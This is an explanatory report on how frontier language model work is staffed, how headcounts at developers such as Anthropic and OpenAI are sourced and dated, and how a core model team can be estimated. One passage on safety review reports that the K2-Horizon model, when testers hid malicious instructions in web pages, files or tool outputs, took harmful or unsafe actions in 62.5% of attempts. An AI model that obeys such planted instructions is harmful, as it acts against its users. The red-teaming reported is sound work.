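# Team size and staffing of frontier language model development

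## The work of building a frontier language model and the people who do it

A language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on very large amounts of it. Developers then train it further to answer questions, reason and carry out tasks. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached at the time. Building one takes large amounts of computing power and people with different skills. Some collect and clean data, some write the software that spreads training over many chips, some design tests, and a few make the decisions that everyone else's work depends on.

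Staffing affects safety as well as cost and speed. The people who build a model are often the ones who notice when it behaves oddly, check it for danger and advise on whether to release it. A developer with too few of these people, or none with time to look, may miss a problem with its model.

The leading companies keep the structure of their training teams secret, according to *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects that draws on off-the-record conversations with leaders at those companies. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, provides a fuller record, documenting six models together with their data, code and training logs. The largest has 375 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It competes with the stronger openly released models of its time, but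 not with the best closed ones. A company serving millions of customers also has work that a university does not. Still, the stages of development in *K2-Horizon* also appear in other developers' lists of contributors.

### Planning, data and small experiments

Planning starts with deciding whether to train a model at all. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a manual from a company that builds and hosts open models, describes a typical failure in which a team gets a hundred chips for three months, picks a model size arbitrarily, and six months later has a model that nobody uses. Someone has to decide what the model is for, and then its size, its architecture (the layout of the network) and the abilities it should have. This is work for very few people, and it takes technical judgement and some knowledge of what users want.

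Data collection can employ many more people. Staff find sources, filter out poor text, and remove test questions that the model could otherwise answer from memory. They also build systems that generate synthetic text, which made up about 10 trillion of the tokens (words or fragments of words) that the K2 Team prepared for its models. The work requires data engineering and a willingness to read many samples. Choosing the mixture of web text, code and mathematics is a much narrower job. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists seven people for acquiring the base data and one for the pretraining mixture.

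Intuition is a poor guide to such choices. For example, Hugging Face warns that scientific papers, which look like excellent training material, can make small models worse because the papers' style is narrow and specialised. So teams run small experiments first. They train a cheap model, change one thing, and keep the change only if it improves the results, or makes the model cheaper or more stable without worsening them.

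Results from small models help only if they carry over to large ones. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an influential demonstration in which OpenAI trained smaller models, fitted a curve relating computing power to loss (the model's prediction error), and used the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss accurately. The K2 Team applied similar reasoning to its learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, and to its data. It chose the data mixture by the test scores it predicted at full scale rather than those it measured in small experiments, and used more web text as a result. However, Hugging Face reports that some promising small-scale results failed to carry over. Many researchers can run experiments at the same time, but it is harder to divide the work of deciding which results to trust.

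Experiments also take up much of a developer's computing power, which has three main uses:

- Research compute goes to experiments and other exploratory work.
- Final training runs produce the models that a developer releases.
- Serving users, which engineers call inference, means running finished models to answer requests.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The shares were 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. The estimates use the research institute Epoch AI's definition of a final run, which includes only the run that produced the released version and excludes the "derisking runs" that prepare for it. R&D compute covers both research and final runs, so the rest of the spending went to experiments, synthetic data, basic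 research and unreleased models. The estimates have wide margins of error. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so their share of the actual calculations is probably smaller than their share of spending.

Serving users is also a large expense. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference. Using press reports of Anthropic's projections, it puts that company's 2025 spending at about $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.7 billion for inference. A staffing plan based only on the final training run would leave out most of the research.

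### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The K2 Team pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens. By the time such a run starts, the team has made most of the important choices, and the daily work is engineering: keeping the chips busy, watching the loss, finding faults and restarting when something breaks. This work needs people who understand both the mathematics of training and software that runs across many machines, and who can be reached at odd hours. Hugging Face restarted one run after a trillion tokens, and the German-English project lists "emergency debugging" among its engineers' contributions.

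Adding people does not help pretraining much. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough compute could now do the main pretraining tasks for a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024 and which is well behind today's frontier. At the frontier, Interconnects says the bottleneck is the final decisions on architecture and data. A developer makes only a few large pretraining runs a year, and each improvement has to fit into one of them. Interconnects says that adding people to those decisions "seems impossible".

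Before post-training, the K2 Team trained the model on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data. During this middle stage, the team increased the amount of text the model can handle at once from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens in four steps. It also added records of AI agents at work, because the finished model was meant to act as an agent.

Post-training, which turns the pretrained model into an assistant, reasoner or agent, is easier to divide. The K2 Team trained five specialist versions of its largest model, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while admitting ignorance. Each version attempted tasks in an environment such as a sandbox or a search engine. A verifier scored the outcome, and training made successful behaviour more likely. The team then merged the five versions' parameters into one model in minutes and trained it on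 demonstrations to fill the remaining gaps.

Different people can build the environments, tasks and scoring rules for each specialism, and subject knowledge matters as much as skill in machine learning. *K2-Horizon* reflects this in its credits, which list 30 core contributors to post-training data and 13 to pretraining methods and infrastructure. The computing for post-training took 13.3 days, not counting the gaps in which staff prepared data and ran small experiments.

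Tülu 3, a post-training recipe from the research institute Ai2, occupied its team from mid-July to 21 November 2024, according to Interconnects. The team evaluated about 1,000 saved versions of models and ran roughly 80% of its experiments on the smallest of its three model sizes. Data curation probably took most of the hours. A project to extend the frontier needs more researchers than one that repeats a documented recipe, which can rely mostly on engineers.

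The extent to which separate groups of people handle each stage varies. Raffel, in *The Five Camps of Language Model Development*, suggests that semi-isolated teams build many frontier models, with one team deciding what to train and how, another supplying the infrastructure, a third supplying the pretraining data, and a fourth doing the post-training. Credits for older OpenAI work match this description. *GPT‑4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023) names one lead each for pretraining research, optimisation, alignment data, research engineering, and deployment research and evaluations.

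In smaller efforts, by contrast, one person can work on nearly every part of the model. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a Japanese model, lists one researcher, Takashi Kodama, under ten of its eleven kinds of contribution, from infrastructure to evaluation, and as the only contributor to post-training methodology. Such a person sees the whole model, but the project also depends heavily on that person staying.

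### Evaluation, safety review and release

Evaluation means measuring what a model can do and where it fails, and it runs through the whole project. Writing tests is easy to divide among many people, but interpreting the results is harder to divide because it requires knowing enough about the training to guess where a failure came from. When the K2 Team tested its merged model, it found that the model had trouble with unfamiliar formats in the software that runs agents, so it aimed the last round of training at that problem. The team's smaller models tended to repeat themselves in loops, so it added a training stage built from examples of the looping.

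In both cases, what the evaluators found was useful because someone could use it in training. Of the 20 people whom the K2 Team credits with evaluation, 11 were also core contributors to data or training. This overlap makes strange results quicker to explain, but it also means that many of the evaluators were checking work in which they had a stake.

Safety review means testing a model for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and judging the results, before anyone uses or releases it. The K2 Team tested its models first as chatbots, on 88 sets of questions, and then as agents, on 311 tasks in browsers, code and file systems. Someone had to select the attacks, build sealed environments in which a harmful action could do no damage, and write the scoring rules. Another language model graded most of the answers, but people graded the 20 agent tasks in which an attacker led the model towards harm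 over several rounds.

The largest model refused plainly harmful chat requests almost every time, but it was far easier to misuse as an agent. When the testers hid malicious instructions in web pages, files or tool outputs, 62.5% of its attempts ended in usable harmful progress or a comparable unsafe action. The team therefore considered the three largest models viable for chat, subject to further testing and safeguards. It supported agent use only if a person approved consequential actions and access to files and code execution was restricted.

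More staff could have run more tests. The review did not cover deception or help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and it did not include attackers who adapted to the model's defences. Turning scores into advice on release is a different kind of work, usually done by a few people, because it requires knowing what the tests missed and how people will use the model.

Developers credit safety work in different ways. The K2 Team's credits have no safety heading. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) lists a separate responsible-AI group with its own director. OpenAI's credits for o1, its 2024 reasoning model, have separate lists for safety, but most of the people named for internal red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) also appear in the research credits.

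Releasing a model takes more engineering. The K2 Team compressed its models to run on cheaper hardware and measured how much accuracy each format lost. Managers, lawyers and safety staff must decide who gets access and on what terms. After release, a developer that sells access has to keep the service running, watch for misuse, answer customers and report faults to the researchers. Much of this work can grow with the business because, as Interconnects points out, people can make many product decisions without working on the model.

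### Who counts as staff

Claims about the size of an AI team often mix up groups that differ greatly in size.

| Group | Who belongs to it | Who falls outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Core model team | People whose daily work decides how a developer trains one particular model | Researchers on other models or long-term questions |
| Research staff | Researchers and engineers who work on models | Product, sales and administrative staff |
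| Company headcount | Everyone a developer employs, including sales, legal and support staff | Contract workers |
| Credited contributors | People whom a model's technical report names as authors or contributors | Anyone the developer leaves unnamed |
| Contract workers | People outside the payroll who write, label or grade training data and model answers | Employees, including those who do similar work |

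The core model team usually stays small while the company around it grows. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found in early March 2026 that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related work was the largest category at both. Openings show where a company wants to grow, not whom it already employs, and one advertisement can lead to several hires or none. Still, a company that hires in these proportions can expand quickly while adding few people who work on models.

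AI developers follow no common rule for whom they credit. In its credits for o1, OpenAI thanks its finance, legal, recruiting and sales staff as groups. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model, lists business and compliance staff by name alongside the engineers, and marks authors whose affiliation has since changed with an asterisk. A long list of contributors may therefore include people who did no training work and people who have left.

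Contract workers are the hardest group for outsiders to see. Denain and Hutcheson found that xAI, the developer of the Grok models, openly advertised for staff to produce human data. Other leading developers also depend on large-scale human labelling, but tend to outsource it or hire less visibly. Two companies with the same headcount may therefore rely on very different amounts of human work.

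## How to count the people behind a model

Counting the people behind a model involves choosing the group that matters, finding the best source for that group, establishing what date the figure describes, and stating how far off it could be. One data company published staff counts of 464 and 10,021 for two OpenAI entities within about half a year. Neither is a good estimate of how many people work at OpenAI, but a reader who skips these steps could mistake either for one.

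### Which group to count

The right group to count depends on the question. Company headcount is enough to compare two developers as businesses, but it is a poor measure of how many people understand a model, because many employees at a large developer never work on one. A manager planning a project needs to know the size of the core model team. A regulator asking how many people could investigate a strange test result needs the number of research staff. A count of credited contributors includes only the people the developer chose to name.

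It also helps to decide whether to count people or full-time equivalents. Ten researchers who each spend half their time on a model are ten people but five full-time equivalents. Filings and press reports usually count people, but a staffing plan needs full-time equivalents.

A developer's staff is harder to count when the developer is part of a larger company. Google employs far more people than work on its Gemini models, so Epoch AI counts only the staff of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI division. That count still isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's, which includes support staff whose counterparts at Google may work outside DeepMind. Some of the Google employees who build AI products may also work outside DeepMind. xAI is similarly hard to count now that it belongs to SpaceX, whose total includes people who build rockets.

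*AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025), the guide to Epoch AI's company database, separates four types of staff count: the full company, the full AI division of a larger company, a single division or role, and contractors. Anyone comparing two figures should check that they are the same type. None of the four corresponds to a core model team, whose size outsiders usually have to estimate.

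### Sources, from strongest to weakest

The table ranks sources for company headcount. For the people behind one particular model, a contributor list ranks first, because filings and press reports rarely break down staffing by model.

| Source | What it is good for | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Securities filing | Company headcount on a stated date | Goes out of date, and may not separate research staff |
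| Company statement | Company headcount, sometimes a division | Rounded, and the company chooses what to disclose |
| Press report | Headcount and hiring plans | Unnamed sources and an unclear date |
| Epoch AI's staff database | Growth over time, with a source for each figure | Repeats any error in the original report |
| Contributor list | People credited with one model | Every developer has its own rules |
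| Job postings | The kinds of staff a company wants | Openings are not people |
| Counts from online profiles | A rough size when nothing else exists | Wrong legal entity, old profiles, people counted twice |

A company that sells shares to the public must describe itself in a prospectus, and the main reason to trust that filing is that investors can sue over false statements in it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission does not vouch for its accuracy, as a standard notice on the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states. Companies can also amend their filings. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) dates from 26 October, and the company filed its third amendment on 17 November, so anyone citing a figure should note which version it came from.

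Anthropic reported in its filing that it had about 5,300 employees across the whole company on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Two Chinese developers, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and MiniMax, also gave the share of their staff in research and development, about 74% at each, in the prospectuses for their Hong Kong listings. That category can include engineers who build products, so it may be wider than research staff as defined here.

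Statements by executives can be accurate too. In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had grown from 300 people to 800 and then to 900 or 950. That last range is very close to the filing's figure for the end of that year. But executives can round numbers, include people who have accepted jobs but not started, or mention headcount only when it makes the company look good.

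In March, Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of the year. The newspaper cited two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Only the first figure belongs in a table of staff numbers, because the second is a plan.

Epoch AI's database gathers figures from company statements and the press. It ranks below those sources because its entries can be no more accurate than the reports they draw on, but it is often the best place to start. Each record links to its source and gives a confidence rating, the date of the count, and the date the count was published. By autumn 2026 the database had grown to 51 staff records, but only five listed a second source, so it is worth reading the linked original before relying on a figure.

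Job postings help track what kinds of people a company wants, but they are hard to turn into headcount. Denain and Hutcheson counted 21 openings in OpenAI's chip programme in March 2026 and put them at 3% of the company's listed roles. That implies roughly 700 openings in total, of which about 50, or 7%, were in research. OpenAI reportedly wanted about 3,500 more employees by the end of the year, so it would have had to hire an average of five people for each of the 700 openings or keep adding new ones.

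The mix of openings also changes quickly. Sales and related work rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings in a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. A research share calculated from old data may therefore be too high. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of postings from both companies, so readers can check whether one month was unusual.

Services that count online profiles are the weakest source. They try to match the employers people list on professional networking sites to companies. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at OpenAI OpCo?* reports 464 employees in December 2025, with an average salary of $75,500. OpenAI OpCo is one of OpenAI's legal entities, and few employees would write its name on a profile. The page also reports that the entity's staff shrank by 14.7% in 2024, when OpenAI was growing fast.

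Revelio Labs' *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?* makes the opposite error, giving 10,021 people in June 2026. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls the company, but the page classifies it as a financial services business. Revelio has probably assigned it profiles of people who work elsewhere in OpenAI, and some of people who don't work at OpenAI at all. Its figure for 2023 was 2,811, when press reports put all of OpenAI at 770.

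Readers can spot some errors without outside knowledge. *How Many People Work at OpenAI?* (2026), published by the sales software company Unify, gives 2,659 employees in total but 5,012 in New York alone. It also describes 886 new hires as 5% of the workforce, although 886 is a third of 2,659. SQ Magazine attributes the same total to an analysis from July 2025, so Unify's April 2026 figure was probably at least nine months old. SQ Magazine also gives OpenAI headcounts of 3,531, 6,400 and 7,077 (including contract workers) at various points in 2024 and 2025. Averaging these figures would not help, because they are counts of different things.

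### What date the figure describes

Epoch AI warns that a headcount may have been obtained months before it was reported. The delay matters little at a company that is growing slowly, but Anthropic's staff grew by a factor of 5.6 in the 21 months covered by its filing. If the growth was steady, it was about 8.6% a month, and the staff doubled every eight and a half months. A count three months old would then need to be raised by 28% to bring it up to date.

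A press profile in May 2026 gave Anthropic about 3,000 employees. If headcount grew steadily between the two figures in the filing, the company reached 3,000 in early March and had 3,500 to 3,800 employees by May. The profile may have used a number that was two months old. Or the number may have been right, and Anthropic then hired much faster, adding about 2,300 people by the end of September. The filing gives headcounts for only two dates, so it cannot show which explanation is correct. A chart of Anthropic's growth should therefore mark the May figure as uncertain.

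OpenAI's figures are harder to date. The technology news outlet The Information keeps a profile of the company's leaders, *OpenAI*, with a staff count at the top. The count was more than 3,000 employees on 26 November 2025 (Palazzolo and Muppidi, 2025) and roughly 4,500 by 26 March 2026 (Palazzolo, Muppidi and Gardizy, 2026). It was the same when Palazzolo (2026) updated the page on 16 July. OpenAI had a plan to add thousands of people, so it seems more likely that the outlet updated other parts of the profile and left the count alone than that the company had barely grown in four months.

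Even official headcounts can cover a period rather than a single day. The first OpenAI entry in Epoch AI's database is 52 people in 2016, taken from a tax form that required the nonprofit to report how many people it employed during the calendar year. That total includes anyone who left before December, but the database dates it to 31 December, so it looks like a count of staff on that day. The difference is small for a company of 52 but could be large for one with high turnover.

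A report can reasonably print an old figure unchanged with its date, or project it forward and label the result as an estimate. Epoch AI projected staff numbers forward to calculate revenue per employee at OpenAI and Anthropic, assuming that they had kept growing at their average rate over the previous six months. Applying the average rate since the end of 2024 to Anthropic gives about 6,300 employees in early December 2026. That estimate is sound only if hiring has not slowed, and it should not appear in a table beside reported counts.

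### The latest headcounts

| Developer | Employees | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 5,300 | 30 September 2026 | Securities filing, reported by EconoTimes |
| OpenAI | Roughly 4,500 | Published 16 July 2026, probably counted by March | Palazzolo |
| Zhipu | About 880, of whom about 74% in R&D | 30 June 2025 | Hong Kong prospectus |
| MiniMax | About 385, of whom about 74% in R&D | 30 September 2025 | Hong Kong prospectus |

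The figures for Zhipu and MiniMax are more than a year old. Both companies have since listed their shares and must publish regular accounts, where readers can look for newer figures. Epoch AI (2025) reported in September 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic still had far fewer staff than Google DeepMind. Anthropic has grown so much since then that this may no longer be true.

Anthropic may have overtaken OpenAI, but the table cannot confirm it because the two companies' figures come from different dates. To reach 8,000 by the end of December, OpenAI would have needed to add about 375 people a month after the March report. On that schedule it would have had nearly 6,000 employees in mid-July and more than 6,800 at the end of September, well above Anthropic's total. If hiring fell far behind the plan, Anthropic is larger. OpenAI's present size can therefore fairly be described as "roughly 4,500 in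 March 2026, with a reported plan for 8,000 by year's end", and a reasonable range for early December is about 4,500 to 8,000.

Both companies were small until recently. In 2023, Pasricha reported in *Pro Weekly* that Anthropic had grown from 85 people at the start of the year to 300, OpenAI from 375 in February to 770, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, from 150 in January to 275. Anthropic then roughly tripled in 2024 and has since grown about 2.7-fold a year. According to the filing's figures, at most 940 of its 5,300 employees in September 2026 could have been on the payroll at the end of 2024, so most had been there for less than 21 months, unless former employees returned.

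Judging by the job postings, much of the recent hiring at both companies was in sales and customer support. Headcount growth is therefore a better measure of how many new people a company must train than of how much research it can do.

### What contributor lists count

Technical reports are the main public record of who worked on a model. They list far more people now than they did in 2020.

| Model | Year of report | People named |
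|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 31 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | About 280 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 2024 | More than 500 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 2024 | About 200 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 2025 | More than 3,000 |

Projects grew, but the rules for giving credit also changed. The GPT-3 paper has a conventional list of authors. For GPT-4, OpenAI credited people for deployment, legal work and communications as well as for training the model. The list has about 280 names, equal to about three quarters of the 375 employees OpenAI had in February 2023, a month before the report came out. It is very unlikely that three quarters of the staff worked mainly on deciding how to train GPT-4.

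Meta's list for Llama 3 is more informative because the company defined core contributors as people who worked on the project for at least two thirds of its duration, and other contributors as those who worked on it for at least a fifth. These thresholds make it possible to estimate full-time equivalents, whereas counting everyone equally would exaggerate the effort. Even Meta's core group is broader than a core model team, because it can include people who worked on the project throughout but didn't decide how the model was trained.

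DeepSeek sorted its contributors to V3 into research and engineering, data annotation, and business and compliance, so a reader who wants to count only research staff can leave out the last two groups. The Gemini 2.5 report covers a family of models and has a single list of about 3,000 contributors. Dividing that total by the number of models would not give the size of each model's team, since many people probably worked on several models or on systems that all of them share.

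Reports from 2026 are still hard to compare. *LLM-jp-4*, for example, lists one researcher under ten kinds of contribution, so adding up the entries under each heading counts that person ten times.

To get a usable count, a researcher can combine all the names into one list, remove duplicates, and set aside business, legal and administrative staff. It also helps to mark anyone who has left, since they count among the people who built the model but not among those available to investigate it now. The next step is to check for a rule about time, like the one in Meta's report. Without such a rule, the result is better described as "people named" than as a team size.

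A model's contributor list usually omits contract workers and many of the engineers who built the training software or cleaned the data for an earlier model, even when the new one depends on their work. A developer may also leave out names to make it harder for competitors to recruit its staff, and some developers publish no list at all. A short list is therefore weak evidence of a small team, particularly when the company has a commercial reason to appear efficient.

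### Contract workers

No public source gives a reliable total for the contract workers behind any current frontier model. Epoch AI tries to count full-time, permanent staff and excludes part-time data contractors from its company totals. Developers often hire contractors through specialist vendors, which assign the same people to several clients. Workers may not know whose model they are helping to train.

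OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT, an early model from 2022 trained to follow instructions. xAI did more of this work in-house. Business Insider reported in September 2025 that xAI had laid off at least 500 people from a data annotation team of about 1,500. Six months later, Denain and Hutcheson still found 27 openings for human data roles at xAI, but no dedicated labelling roles at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

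A company's headcount depends partly on whether it employs its annotators directly. If two developers each used 1,500 annotators, and only one employed them directly, its headcount would be 1,500 higher for the same amount of human work.

Where the number of workers is unknown, spending can provide an estimate. Suppose a developer pays vendors $100 million a year for human data, at an average of $50 an hour including the vendors' margin. These are illustrative numbers, not those of any company. The money buys two million hours of work:

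- If everyone works full time, at 1,800 hours a year, that is about 1,100 people.
- If they average ten hours a week throughout the year, it is about 3,800 people.

The estimate also depends on pay. A doctor or mathematician writing difficult problems may cost several times as much per hour as someone comparing two chatbot answers, so a developer that moves towards expert data can spend more on fewer workers. Hours are the better unit for most purposes. An outsider asking a developer about its contract workers should request the hours bought in a year, the types of work, and whether the figure includes people employed by vendors.

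### From company headcount to core model team

The following example estimates the core model team for a frontier model at Anthropic in September 2026. It starts from the best available headcount and narrows it in steps. Only the headcounts and one percentage come from published sources. The other percentages are assumed ranges, wide enough to show how much the estimate depends on them.

| Step | Assumption | Low | High |
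|---|---|---|---|
| Research staff among the 940 employees at the end of 2024 | 40% to 60% | 376 | 564 |
| Research staff among the 4,360 people added since | 12% to 25% | 523 | 1,090 |
| All research staff | Sum of the two rows above | 899 | 1,654 |
| Research staff working on this model | 30% to 60% | 270 | 992 |
| Core model team | 25% to 50% of those working on the model | 67 | 496 |

The estimate treats early and recent staff separately because a young AI company tends to be mostly researchers and engineers, and adds salespeople once it has a product. The range of 40% to 60% for 2024 is a judgement. It is lower than the 74% at Zhipu and MiniMax because their category is probably broader and Anthropic already had a substantial business by then.

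For the people added since, the lower figure for the research share is 12%, which was research's share of Anthropic's openings in March 2026. The upper figure is about twice that, because sales made up a smaller part of hiring a year earlier and one advertisement for a research engineer can produce several hires. The calculation also assumes that researchers and other staff left at similar rates.

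The next step removes people working on other models or on long-term questions. Anthropic develops several models and does research that may not affect the next release, such as studying how models work internally. The last step keeps only people whose daily work determines how the company trains this model. It leaves out, for example, an engineer who maintains a cluster used by everyone, or a researcher who runs a standard test on each new version.

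The result is a range from about 70 to 500 people, with a midpoint of about 180, which is the same factor away from both ends. The number of research staff, the share working on this model and the share of those in the core team could each be off by a factor of about 1.4 in either direction. Reaching either end of the range requires all three errors to push the estimate the same way, which is unlikely if they are unrelated. Independent errors can be combined by adding the squares of their logarithms, taking the square root and converting back from logarithms. This gives a factor of about 1.8, which narrows the range to roughly 100 to 330 people.

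That calculation depends on its assumptions. If only 10% of the people working on the model belonged to its core team, the low end would fall below 30. It is therefore better to report "probably between 100 and 330, on these assumptions" than "about 180". Applying the Chinese companies' 74% to all of Anthropic would have given too high a figure, more than 3,900 research staff, at a company where sales was the largest category of hiring.

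Even if Anthropic published the exact number of its research staff, the high estimate would still be four times the low one because of the last two assumptions. A board member or regulator who can question the company should ask how many people spend most of their working time on this model, and how many of those help decide how to train it.

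## How to divide the work, and how large the core team should be

A core model team of 100 to 330 people, the size estimated for Anthropic, is too big for everyone to discuss every choice, so the developer has to decide which work to give to separate teams and which to leave to a small group. Extra staff speed up work that people can do separately, such as collecting data, but they can slow down decisions that affect one another, such as the choice of architecture and data mixture.

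### Why some work divides easily

Data work is easy to divide. One person can clean medical text while another looks for good mathematics problems, without either needing to follow the other's progress, and each produces a dataset that someone else can test. Evaluations and much product work divide in a similar way. Nathan Lambert, the researcher who writes Interconnects, considers teams for data, evaluations and integrations very easy to enlarge.

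Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar distinction on the company's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). He said that hundreds or thousands of people could work productively on the systems behind Instagram, Facebook and advertising. People there have good tools for testing their own changes, and nobody needs to understand the whole system. For frontier research he wanted "the smallest group that can hold the whole thing in their head".

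Architecture and data are harder to separate. A model that handles longer documents needs more memory, so the engineers may have to change the architecture or split the model across chips differently. The model also needs more long documents to learn from, and these take up a share of the data mixture that would otherwise go to something else, perhaps code. Someone has to decide whether better handling of long documents justifies weaker coding.

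Testing can settle only some of these questions. Ten experiments are enough to show which of ten proposed changes to keep if the changes have no effect on one another, but if they interact, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and no developer can try them all at full scale. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, said in Sequoia Capital's interview *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that one large pretraining run occupies a whole data centre for months. A few people therefore have to choose a combination from incomplete evidence, and they need to know about all ten changes to do it.

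### The arithmetic of coordination

A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, because each person can pair with n − 1 others and multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice. A group ten times as large therefore has roughly a hundred times as many pairs.

| People | Possible pairs | Links if people work in teams of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 45 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 495 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 4,995 |

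The last column assumes that people talk to everyone in their own team and that only team leads talk to other teams. A hundred people in ten teams have 450 links within the teams and 45 among the leads. For 1,000 people, the leads also form groups of ten, and the heads of those groups talk to one another.

Dividing people into teams in this way removes 90% of the links at 100 people and 99% at 1,000. However, a message between people in different teams has to pass through their leads, which may take five steps in the larger organisation, and details get lost on the way. If two teams' work interacts, their members will need to talk directly, regardless of the organisation chart.

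Most pairs of people in a large company never need to speak, so the practical limit on a team's size depends on how much time each pair needs together. Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and each pair needs an hour. Each member of a ten-person team then spends nine hours a week coordinating. The team's total time for other work is greatest at about 20 people and falls to zero at 41. If each pair needs only ten minutes, the peak comes at about 120 people. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a group making closely connected decisions has to be much smaller than a group collecting data.

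Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. This is now called Brooks's law. Newcomers need training from people who would otherwise be doing the work, they increase the amount of coordination needed, and some tasks can't be split.

Suppose a team of ten has eight weeks left, or 80 person-weeks of work. The manager adds five people, who each need four weeks to become useful and take up half of a colleague's time until then. Training takes 10 person-weeks, and the newcomers contribute 20. But the number of pairs of people who must coordinate rises from 45 to 105. If each pair spends an hour a week coordinating, the added pairs use up 24 person-weeks, and the team ends up with 66 person-weeks instead of 80.

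Brooks himself called the law an outrageous oversimplification. In the example, it stops applying when more than 15 weeks are left, because the five newcomers would then be a net gain. If they formed a separate team with a single link to the original one, they would be a net gain after about seven weeks. A developer that expects to need more people should therefore hire them well before a large run and give late arrivals work they can do on their own.

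### How training organisations succeed and fail

Lambert has published a list of recommendations for managing training teams. Because some of it comes from off-the-record conversations, readers can't check which company a lesson comes from. Successful companies also tend to have more computing power, which Lambert regards as the largest factor in success. The list is advice from someone who has done the work, but it doesn't prove that a particular team structure causes good results.

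Lambert mainly advises keeping the core team small as the company grows, preferably in one room, and enlarging other teams only where they don't have to design things jointly. One team can work on post-training methods while others handle the model's character or prepare versions for customers. Long-term research belongs outside the core team, which plans only one or two models ahead and would keep putting it off. Engineers should work closely with researchers, because they have to build tools for the next generation of models and need to know what it will require.

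OpenAI tried to remove the distinction between researchers and engineers. McGrew said the company called everyone a "member of the technical staff" because, at older laboratories, people with doctorates did the research and left data and implementation to software engineers. These researchers never got close enough to the data or the systems to understand them fully.

Leaders also need to hear from the people training a model before moving resources, because those people are the first to learn what works. Lambert warns against leaders who impose a technique that experiments don't support, or who delay a release until their teams produce the results they demanded. Projects can also fail because the developer trains too many models for each improvement, or relies too heavily on one evaluation.

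Another danger is that teams push their own work into the model to get credit for it. Suppose eight teams each add a dataset that raises the score on their own test by 2 points and lowers each of the other seven scores by 0.3. Every team can show an experiment in which its data helped. But if the effects are additive, combining all eight datasets lowers every score by 0.1 points, so somebody needs the authority to reject a dataset even when its team's experiment looks successful.

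That is hard on researchers, who often come from universities, where the order of names on a paper matters a great deal. McGrew sometimes had to ask people to give up a project they cared about, or to share credit for a breakthrough they could have made alone. OpenAI listed itself as first author on some papers to avoid arguments, which worked for a time.

### Finding a method takes more people than repeating it

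Tülu 3, Ai2's four-month post-training project, had more than 20 authors, with more researchers than engineers. The team evaluated about 1,000 saved model versions, or nearly eight a day. Each version had about ten evaluations, so the team had up to 10,000 scores to interpret. A frontier developer with hundreds of target evaluations could have hundreds of thousands of scores, and according to Lambert, there is no established way to manage data for so many targets.

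Lambert estimates that two to four engineers could apply the Tülu approach now that the team has documented it. He also says extending the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work, which roughly matches the difference in team size. The claim that five to ten people could now retrain GPT-4 also depends on repeating known work being easier than extending the frontier. Knowing how much of the method is already known therefore helps a manager decide how many people to hire. A team of four has at most six pairs of people to coordinate, while a team of 20 has up to 190.

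A larger team might not have finished Tülu 3 any sooner, because each person would have had a smaller share of the GPUs (the chips that do the training). Lambert names computing power as the main bottleneck, ahead of the shortage of people willing to keep working through data experiments. The project used 100 to 600 GPUs at any one time. The smallest experiments needed at least eight GPUs for up to a day, so with 100 GPUs only 12 could run at once, fewer than one per author.

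Continuity would have helped more. Lambert thinks that a team working on the same goal all year could have reached the same results about a month faster, because starting a project and managing its release take time. But after Tülu 3 the researchers had other interests, and the team didn't start on a successor right away. A company whose revenue depends on its models has a stronger reason to keep such a team together.

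### What happens when a developer grows quickly

Calvin French-Owen writes in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that the company had just over 1,000 people when he joined as an engineer in May 2024. A year later it had more than 3,000, and he had been there longer than about 70% of them. The number of possible pairs of employees had grown about ninefold. By his account, communication, reporting lines, hiring and the process for shipping products all broke as the company grew.

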